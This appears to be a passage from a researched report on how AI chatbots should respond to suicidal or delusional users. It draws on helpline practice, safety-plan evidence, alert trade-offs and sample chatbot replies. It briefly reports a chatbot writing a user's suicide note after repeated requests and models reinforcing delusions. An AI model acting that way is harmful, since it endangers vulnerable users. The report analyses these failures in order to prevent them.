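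988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous, and that it is questionable how well a police response prevents suicide. It still contacts them without consent in some cases because the reasons for preventing a death remain when someone is unable or unwilling to agree.

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, rejects that reasoning. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), it calls for an end to interventions without consent and for more money for crisis care that people agree to. Nearly 90% of participants in its study said they hadn't wanted to deal with emergency services, and 80% hadn't wanted to go to hospital (reported in Ruhman, *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988*).

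Mad in America describes another survey of hotline users, in which 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling. Respondents also worried about losing a job, having neighbours find out that they were gay or transgender, and renewed contact with abusive relatives. These groups are small or self-selected, and unwanted help may still have done some good, since some patients who had denied needing hospital later said they had needed it. But the harms that people in these groups describe are real, and a count of prevented suicides would leave them out.

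### How many alerts would be false

Trusted Contact should raise fewer false alarms than a detector alone because people review what the software flags, but it can't avoid them entirely. Suppose a million users have named a contact, and 100 of them are in enough danger in a given week to justify an alert. That is far fewer than the 1,500 who would show signs of suicidal planning or intent at OpenAI's estimated rate, because not all of them would be in immediate danger.

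Suppose also that the software flags nine in ten people in danger and one in a thousand of everybody else. The reviewers then approve nine in ten of the correct flags and one in ten of the false ones. These rates are made up.

| Stage | In serious danger | Not in serious danger | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a contact | 100 | 999,900 | not applicable |
| Conversations the software flags | 90 | about 1,000 | 92% |
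| Alerts the reviewers send | 81 | about 100 | 55% |

The reviewers remove most of the software's mistakes, but more than half the alerts are still false, and no alert goes out for 19 people in danger. Reviewers would have to read a flagged conversation about every nine minutes, day and night. Being right nine times in ten would be impressive, since even clinicians predict suicide badly.

If they were stricter and approved only one in fifty of the false cases, but as a result only two-thirds of the real ones, they would send 60 correct alerts and 20 false ones. The share of false alerts would fall to 25%, but the number of people in danger for whom no alert was sent would rise from 19 to 40. Any threshold involves a trade-off between false alerts and missed cases. OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in June 2025.

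The acceptable number of false alerts depends on who receives them. If a brother calls his sister after an alert and finds her miserable but safe, he has probably done her no harm, and she may be glad he called. A hundred needless police visits would be much harder to defend.

### Lives saved against disclosure deterred

People who favour escalation can point to Rottenberg's case. Her conversations with a chatbot contained information that might have saved her, and nobody who loved her knew. They argue that a company that can see a user may die tonight does not respect her by putting her privacy before her life, because she can recover from embarrassment or even from a bad night in hospital.

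Opponents reply that the company only has this information because the user thought it was private. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using the 988 crisis line would bring the police and 40% that it would lead to a forced hospital stay. If people come to expect the same of chatbots, some will stop mentioning suicide to them, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone it might have alerted can help.

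Both effects probably exist, and the disagreement is mostly about their size. Suppose 1,000 people in serious danger would confide in a chatbot that alerted nobody, and alerts would make 200 of them keep quiet. The company could then send alerts about at most 800. Whether alerts save lives overall depends on how much they help those 800 and how much the other 200 lose by keeping quiet. Nobody appears to have measured either for chatbots. The poll recorded fears, which may overstate how many people would stay silent.

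Letting people opt in avoids much of this conflict. People who would hide things to avoid an alert can leave Trusted Contact off and keep talking, while others get a safeguard they chose. But it doesn't protect people who never opt in and tell only the chatbot, as Rottenberg did. For them, a company could start by asking why they can't tell anyone and helping them find the words, which Whiteside thought was missing.

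## How to refuse, end and hand over: human practice and one worked conversation

Crisis-line counsellors and therapists also have to stop talking to people who want to continue. Their rules for doing this are mostly untested, but they come from decades of trying to end contact without abandoning anyone.

### How helplines end a call

Under 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a counsellor on the American crisis line first makes a connection and checks that the caller is safe for the moment, then listens to their story and works out a safety plan with them. The counsellor wraps up and offers a follow-up contact only after these steps. A chatbot that closes the conversation at the first mention of suicide skips the steps that make this ending tolerable.

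The Nightline Association's *Call Taking Policy* says volunteers at Nightlines, Britain's student helplines, must make sure callers know they can ring again, unless the call was inappropriate. Some busy Nightlines limit calls to 60, 90 or 120 minutes, though they commonly exempt suicide calls. The association suggests one set phrase to warn callers that the limit is near and another for when it arrives. It also suggests that volunteers say "Nightline" instead of "I" when explaining sensitive rules, so that callers know the volunteer didn't make the decision.

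People who call helplines very often are a harder case, and the most like heavy chatbot users. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, found that 3% of callers to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, made 60% of the calls. Of 69 frequent callers who answered a survey, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. But the researchers thought that unlimited, anonymous access encouraged frequent callers to keep calling.

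In Britain, Samaritans restricts people who spend 20 hours on the line, or make 100 calls, within 30 days, according to its *I have been restricted from calling*. These callers hear a recording that asks them to leave a message. A support officer then rings back to ask why they need the service so much, suggest other help and see whether they can agree a plan for further calls. If the caller and officer never speak, or the officer still thinks the restriction is necessary, it lasts 30 days. Samaritans gives these callers a reason, a chance to be heard and a way to resume calling, but it hears from them only after the restriction has started.

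LifeLine International, a network of crisis lines, advises against "punitive denial of service" because it could be harmful. Its *Frequent Caller Management* (2026) recommends talking honestly with people about how often they call. It also recommends training workers to explore why someone is reluctant to use other help, instead of just offering another referral.

There isn't much evidence for any of this advice. *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara, Côté and Dargis) collected ten recommendations from 27 studies and found little data on whether any of them work. Some researchers recommend limiting calls, while others think limits abandon people whose risk of suicidal behaviour may be twice that of the usual caller. Pirkis and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a frequent caller speaks to one trained worker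 at agreed times but can still ring the ordinary line in an acute crisis. They wanted a randomised trial before anyone adopted it widely.

Therapists have firmer rules. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, quoted in The Trust's *Client termination*, tells psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Psychologists should normally discuss the ending with the client beforehand and suggest other providers. According to the Society for Psychotherapy's *Termination and abandonment*, a therapist may skip these steps if threatened or endangered by the client or someone connected with the client.

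The clause about harm supports ending a conversation that feeds a delusion. But the therapist must still prepare the client and suggest where else to go, which an error message doesn't do. The exception for threats does little to justify an abrupt ending by a chatbot, since a user can't physically endanger it.

### Safety plans

A safety plan is a short written list of what a person can do when suicidal thoughts return. It usually covers warning signs, ways of coping alone, distractions, people to contact, professional help and how to make the surroundings safer. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the psychologists who designed the best-known version, have the clinician hear the story of the crisis before filling in the form, and follow up afterwards (*The Safety Plan Intervention*, 2017). A chatbot that produced a finished plan from the student's opening message would skip the step where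 she works out what might help her.

*Re-imagining crisis care* describes the training for a British programme in which practitioners asked open questions so that patients would supply their own strategies. They then asked what might stop the patient from using each strategy and how to overcome that obstacle. For example, someone who lists her brother as a contact but is too ashamed to ring him needs to talk about that obstacle more than she needs his number.

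Safety plans have largely replaced no-suicide contracts, in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. According to *Safety Planning*, an article on hospital discharge, there is no evidence that these contracts work. Patients may also hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician.

The evidence for safety plans in adults is fairly good. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that the combined risk of suicide attempts and deaths was 43% lower with a plan than without one (relative risk 0.57). Studies of young people have been smaller and less rigorous.

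The best-known study followed American veterans for six months after a visit to an emergency department. Among the 1,186 who received a plan and follow-up calls, 3.0% showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who received usual care. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, although people sometimes call the study a randomised trial.

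Another study covered nearly 1,400 suicidal patients who visited eight emergency departments. Brown University (2017) reported that those who got specialised screening, help with safety planning and follow-up calls had a 20% lower relative risk of a new attempt and made 30% fewer attempts in total. Neither study can separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls. Plans seem to work better with follow-up and referral than alone, according to *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, so a plan that a chatbot writes and never mentions again may help less than one it follows up.

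### Caring contacts

Caring contacts are brief messages, usually sent over a year or two, that express concern and ask for nothing. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto first tested them in 1976, on patients who had refused treatment after leaving hospital or had dropped out of it. Fewer of those who received his letters died by suicide, according to *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. This is encouraging for a user who declines every referral, because Motto's patients had done much the same.

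Later results are weaker. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, pooled six randomised trials with 6,218 participants. People who received the messages made fewer suicide attempts in the first year, but the results for deaths and hospital visits were compatible with either benefit or harm.

The largest study, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, covered 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. Receiving the letters was not associated with suicide attempts, though veterans who received them used more mental health care. The trial appears to have randomised who signed the letters, not whether veterans received any, so it is weaker evidence about the letters' effect than its size suggests.

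Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, pooled trials of follow-up messages and calls, safety plans and short therapies. Across 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with such help. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 11 would do so with this help. After adjusting for trials that may have gone unpublished, the figure would be about 13, and the difference from 15 could be due to chance. They found no reliable evidence that this help got more people into mental health care. Only one of the 36 trials they reviewed used digital technology.

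A chatbot company could send the student a message the next day: "Last night sounded very hard. I hope today is easier. You don't need to reply." The company should ask her permission first, because a flatmate might see the message on her phone. The message also shouldn't invite her back to the app, since the company profits when she returns and a caring message could easily become an advertisement. Motto's letters came from people at a hospital, and a message from software may mean less to her.

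### The student asks for the letter

The table shows four turns of the student's conversation, with a poor and a better reply to each. In the last column, "chatbot evidence" means research on chatbots or their users, "analogy" means research or experience in places such as hospitals and helplines, and "judgement" means that nobody appears to have tested the step.

| What the student does | Poor reply | Better reply | Basis for the better reply |
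|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a goodbye letter to her brother | "I can't help with that." | "I won't write that letter, because it could make tonight more dangerous for you. Have you been having thoughts of suicide?" | Chatbot evidence for giving a reason; analogy for asking about suicide |
| Ignores the question and says the company is only protecting itself | "Our policies exist to keep users safe." | "That may be part of it. I still won't write the letter, but what you tell me can change how I help. What did you want him to know?" | Analogy for inviting her to speak; judgement for admitting the company's motive |
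| Says she isn't going to ring a crisis line | "You must call the crisis line now." | "All right. What puts you off calling?" | Analogy |
| Pastes in her own draft and asks for better grammar | "Promise me you'll be here tomorrow and I'll tidy it up." | "I won't work on the letter in any form. I'd like to help you plan how to get through to morning. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" | Analogy for the plan; judgement for letting a chatbot make it |

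The evidence for replacing the bare refusal is moderately strong for ordinary users, who dislike flat refusals and prefer partial help. But no experiment has shown that giving a reason would, by itself, comfort someone in the student's state. The direct question about suicide comes from crisis-line practice. 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide, ideally within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat. Counsellors must also ask whether the person has done anything to harm themselves that day. If the student said yes to that question, emergency help would come before everything else in the table.

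When she objects, the better reply lets her have a say without suggesting that she can change the decision. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's randomised experiment, students thought a procedure was fairer when they could comment on a decision that was already final. Although this is strong evidence about how students felt about a work task, it is weak evidence about someone who may be suicidal. The reply must also keep to the refusal if she asks again, since ChatGPT wrote Sophie Rottenberg's note on her third request.

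LifeLine International's advice and the British training both support asking what puts her off calling, but no trial has isolated the effect of this question. The chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested hardly ever asked it, though that doesn't show that asking would get more people to call. Callers sometimes decline referrals from trained counsellors too. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* reports that of 646 calls to the American veterans' line in one week, 16% ended unresolved or with the caller declining a referral.

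If she says she is afraid of the police, the chatbot shouldn't promise that nobody will come. It could explain that some lines send help without consent as a last resort, then look for one that doesn't. Samaritans NYC's *Hotline FAQ*, for example, states that its hotline doesn't trace calls or send anyone without the caller's consent. The chatbot could offer her that choice only if it asked why she was refusing instead of repeating the same number.

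Asking her to promise she'll be there tomorrow would make it harder for her to admit later that she was still in danger. If she says she has suicidal thoughts but doesn't intend to act tonight, she and the chatbot can start on a safety plan. It could ask how she can tell a night is getting worse, what has helped before and who she could bear to be near. The evidence for safety plans comes from clinicians who could call their patients afterwards, so a plan made with a chatbot should include at least one person who will check on her.

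What the chatbot should do next depends on her answer about tonight.

### If she may die tonight

Suppose she writes that there is no point in planning because she won't be alive in the morning. A poor reply would be "I can't continue this conversation. Please contact a crisis line." A better one would be "I think your life is in danger and you need a person with you. Can you call the emergency services now, or would it be easier to ring your brother first? You can keep writing to me while you do it."

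Crisis-line experience supports both continuing the conversation and giving her a choice. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) uses counsellors' accounts of 491 calls from people they thought were at imminent risk. In 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step towards safety. In 43.6%, the caller agreed to do something themselves to reduce the danger, and in 25.5%, they agreed to involve another person. In 39.1%, the counsellor judged that the risk had fallen enough that emergency services weren't needed.

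The counsellors rated their own calls, and there was no comparison group. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* also lists nine helpline studies, all of which found less suicidal distress after a call. These results reasonably support keeping her talking, but only by analogy. Recent chatbot models rarely give dangerous help in simulated conversations, which makes staying in the conversation less risky but doesn't show that it saves anyone.

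A company must also make sure the chatbot can do what it has promised. If the student reaches the message limit on a free account, the conversation stops just as it would if the chatbot had ended it. The company could lift the limit in an emergency, much as Nightlines do for suicide calls.

People who favour refusing and referring would have the chatbot say little beyond urging her to get help now. Those who favour continued contact would have it stay with her through the phone call and afterwards, in case nobody answers. People who support ending some conversations could accept that this is the wrong time to do it, as Anthropic did in its instructions to Claude. They might still make an exception for a companion app that tends to encourage users' plans, because handing over to a person at once could be safer than letting the app continue.

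### If the conversation is feeding a delusion

Now suppose she answers that she has no wish to die and has had no thoughts of suicide. She says she has worked out that the university's emails contain coded instructions to leave for another city, and she wants the letter to explain this to her brother. She has been decoding the emails with the chatbot for three nights and has barely slept. Continuing the conversation could still make her worse.

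A poor reply would be "This conversation has ended because it violated our usage policies." It gives no useful reason, and she might take it as proof that somebody wants to stop her. The table shows what an announced pause could contain instead.

| Part of the pause | What the chatbot could write | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "I've helped you look for messages in those emails, and I think I've made things worse. I don't believe the messages are there." | Chatbot evidence that models can reinforce delusions; judgement on the wording |
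| Safety check | "Before we stop, do you feel safe where you are?" | Analogy with crisis lines |
| Warning | "I'll answer two more messages tonight." | Analogy with Nightlines |
| Length | "Then I'll stop until nine tomorrow, so you can sleep." | Judgement |
| Other help | "Please tell your brother or a doctor that you've hardly slept." | Analogy with therapists' rules |
| Way back | "If you feel in danger before nine, write and tell me. I'll answer." | Analogy with Pirkis and colleagues' untested proposal |

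The pause would have to cover her whole account. She could still claim to be in danger just to get the chatbot back. The chatbot should answer anyway, but talk only about her safety, not the emails.

The three views differ most here. Supporters of ending conversations would start the pause tonight because every further exchange keeps her awake longer. People who favour continued contact would stop discussing the emails but keep talking about anything else, since she may have nobody else awake to talk to. Under the refuse-and-refer approach, the chatbot would decline to decode any more emails and urge her to see a doctor soon, without necessarily ending the conversation.

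Dropping the subject seems the better first step if the chatbot can manage it, because wrongly refusing to discuss some emails harms her much less than wrongly leaving her without any replies for a night. But some recent models still reinforced delusions in a large share of simulated conversations. If the chatbot keeps returning to the codes, the company has a stronger reason to impose the full pause.

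### If the company has to alert someone

Finally, suppose she says she might kill herself tonight and won't contact anyone, and she has previously named her brother as her trusted contact. The company's reviewers decide to alert him. "Your trusted contact has been notified for your safety" would be a poor message because she would have to guess what he knows. A better one, sent before the alert, would be "The company is going to ask your brother to check on you, because you may be in danger tonight. He won't see what you wrote. Is there any reason it would be unsafe for him to know?"

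If she has no objection on those grounds, the chatbot can ask whether she would like to message him first, or what she would like him to say when he rings. This gives her some influence over how he finds out, even though she can no longer prevent it. Hospital patients felt less coerced when they thought staff had listened to them. That finding supports these questions by analogy, but it is only correlational. It also favours asking him before anyone calls the police. *We don't talk about these things* describes a veteran who was comfortable confiding in a crisis-line counsellor but disliked that the police then came to his house.

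Telling her first isn't always safe. If she has written that she will act at once if anyone tries to stop her, the company should reach her brother before the chatbot mentions him. The same applies if she has threatened the person the company needs to warn. Similarly, when a relative reports someone to the 988 Lifeline, counsellors may keep the relative's name secret if revealing it could put either of them in more danger. How a chatbot should recognise these cases is a matter of judgement.

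People who favour referral would welcome the alert as a way to reach a person when the student won't. Those who favour continued contact would worry that she might stop confiding in the chatbot, so they would want it to keep talking to her while she waits for the call. Those who favour ending the conversation might think the chatbot can safely withdraw after the alert. Some people reject any alert the user hasn't agreed to, as Trans Lifeline rejects crisis line interventions without consent. The student agreed in advance, but she may have changed her mind since.

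The chatbot should not withdraw as soon as the alert goes out, because her brother may be asleep. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires crisis centres that send emergency services to check that they reached the person. A supervisor must also review each case, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less intrusive would have worked. A chatbot company could adopt both rules by asking her brother to confirm that he has spoken to her, and by having someone check the next day whether it needed to involve him.
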